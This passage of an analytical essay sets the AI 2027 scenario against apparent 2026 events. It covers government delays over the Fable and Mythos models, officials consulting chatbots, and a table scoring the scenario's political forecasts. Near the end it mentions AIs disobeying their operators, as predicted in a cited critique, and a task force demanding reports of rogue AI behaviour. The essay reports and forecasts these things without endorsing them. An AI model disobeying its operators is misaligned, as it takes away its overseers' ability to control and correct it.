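| Shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12 to 13 | About a day |
| Assess the lattice results | November 30 to December 3 | 3 days |
| Revive the cancelled executive order | May 21 to June 2 | 12 days |
| Lift the directive on Fable and Mythos | June 12 to 30 | 18 days |
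| Get Mythos to CISA | Before April 21 to about June 10 | At least 7 weeks |
| Complete the task force's work | October 15 to February 12, 2027 | 120 days, if it meets its deadline |

The Fable directive fits the pattern in *AI 2027*, where the president gets quick results from people he can command or pay. CISA's wait for guidance doesn't fit, because the president commands both CISA and the White House staff who failed to provide it. Much of the delay came from inside the executive branch, where *AI 2027* portrays almost no delay.

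With the AI of spring 2026, the delay mostly meant that some flaws in civilian networks went unfixed for longer. If AI sped up algorithmic progress 50-fold, as Agent-4 does, a 50-day delay would span almost seven years of progress at the ordinary pace. A government this disorganized could run out of time to decide before the matter reached anyone with the power to decide it.

Speed also made the Fable directive worse in some ways. Lutnick's letter took effect before the company had seen written evidence, and the government withdrew it in less than three weeks. The published record doesn't show whether the controls had served their purpose by then or had been a mistake. A slower process with agreed tests might have prevented the shutdown, or it might have left a real weakness open during the debate.

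### Do senior officials already take advice from AI?

A few officials are known to have consulted chatbots in their work. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used them for a second opinion, such as asking what other countries had done or whether he should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said that he didn't give them sensitive information. *New Scientist* had earlier used a freedom of information request to get the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In October 2025, Major General William Taylor, an American commander in South Korea, told reporters that he was using a chatbot to improve how he made decisions.

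These are small uses, and none of the accounts shows an AI changing a decision. But they show that leaders start consulting AI without any formal program, since an official needs only a phone to get a second opinion. This makes the months before Agent-5 reaches the cabinet in *AI 2027* seem rather long.

Government documents describe AI finding software flaws and helping citizens use public services, but they don't describe a president or cabinet weighing AI advice on whether to restrict AI. The Super Intelligence Force asked human science advisers for its report. Intelligence agencies could be using AI to prepare briefings without the leaders who receive them knowing. Secrecy would hide such uses, so their absence from the news is weak evidence that they don't happen.

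### Scoring the political predictions

In its reviews, the AI Futures Project mostly measures the pace of AI, which it puts at 65–90% of the scenario's pace during 2026. December 2026 is 20 months after the scenario came out, so at those speeds the real world has reached the scenario's 13th to 18th month, between May and October 2026. If a political event that the scenario places in late 2026 has not happened by December, the scenario may therefore be wrong only about the timing.

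Some of the "predictions" in this table are events that the story would surely have included if its authors had expected them.

| What *AI 2027* leads readers to expect | What had happened by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The Defense Department contracts with the leading AI company in 2026 through a route outside most procurement rules | It made such an agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, in June 2025 | Right, but early |
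| Congress doesn't take control of the leading companies | Bills and drafts, while the White House relied on voluntary commitments | Right |
| The government doesn't interfere with the release of leading models | The Commerce Department shut two of them off for 18 days | Wrong |
| China merges its leading AI companies' research into one state-backed effort in mid-2026 | Plans for laws and safety standards, but no announced merger | Wrong so far |
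| A small silo hides the best AI from the public and Congress in early 2027 | Anthropic announced Mythos but restricted its use | Not yet testable |
| China steals the best American model, and a leak leads to an Oversight Committee, in 2027 | An earlier leak about OpenAI, and a task force without control of any company | Not yet testable |

The two correct predictions were fairly easy, because Congress rarely passes a major technology law within 20 months and the Pentagon was already buying software from technology companies. The failure to predict the Fable directive is more informative, because officials used a power that the story's president never uses against OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project had adjusted its assumptions before the directive. Its early 2026 story about competing AIs includes several companies close to the lead and a somewhat more competent American government. The first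 change has held up well, but it is debatable whether the government acted competently in June 2026.

Harms's MIRI critique of *AI 2027*, written from outside the project, did better on some of the politics. Harms expected companies to publicize their best models and officials to hear about them early, and doubted that anyone could predict Trump. The critique did less well on how much people would care about misbehaving AIs. Harms expected that in 2027 AIs would be disobeying their operators and almost nobody except alignment researchers would care. By October 2026, a task force that included the vice president was demanding reports of rogue behavior, though it hadn't yet required anyone to prevent it.

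Other outsiders were more critical of the government's ability to use what it learned. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from a legal policy institute that often opposes the administration, argued in June that cuts to agencies, contradictory impulses and the influence of outside interests had undermined trust in Washington's ability to oversee AI. What happened at CISA in the spring supports the point about cuts, and the May phone calls support the point about outside interests. The president in *AI 2027* is also open to tech industry influence, but his agencies carry out his orders promptly and seldom contradict one another.
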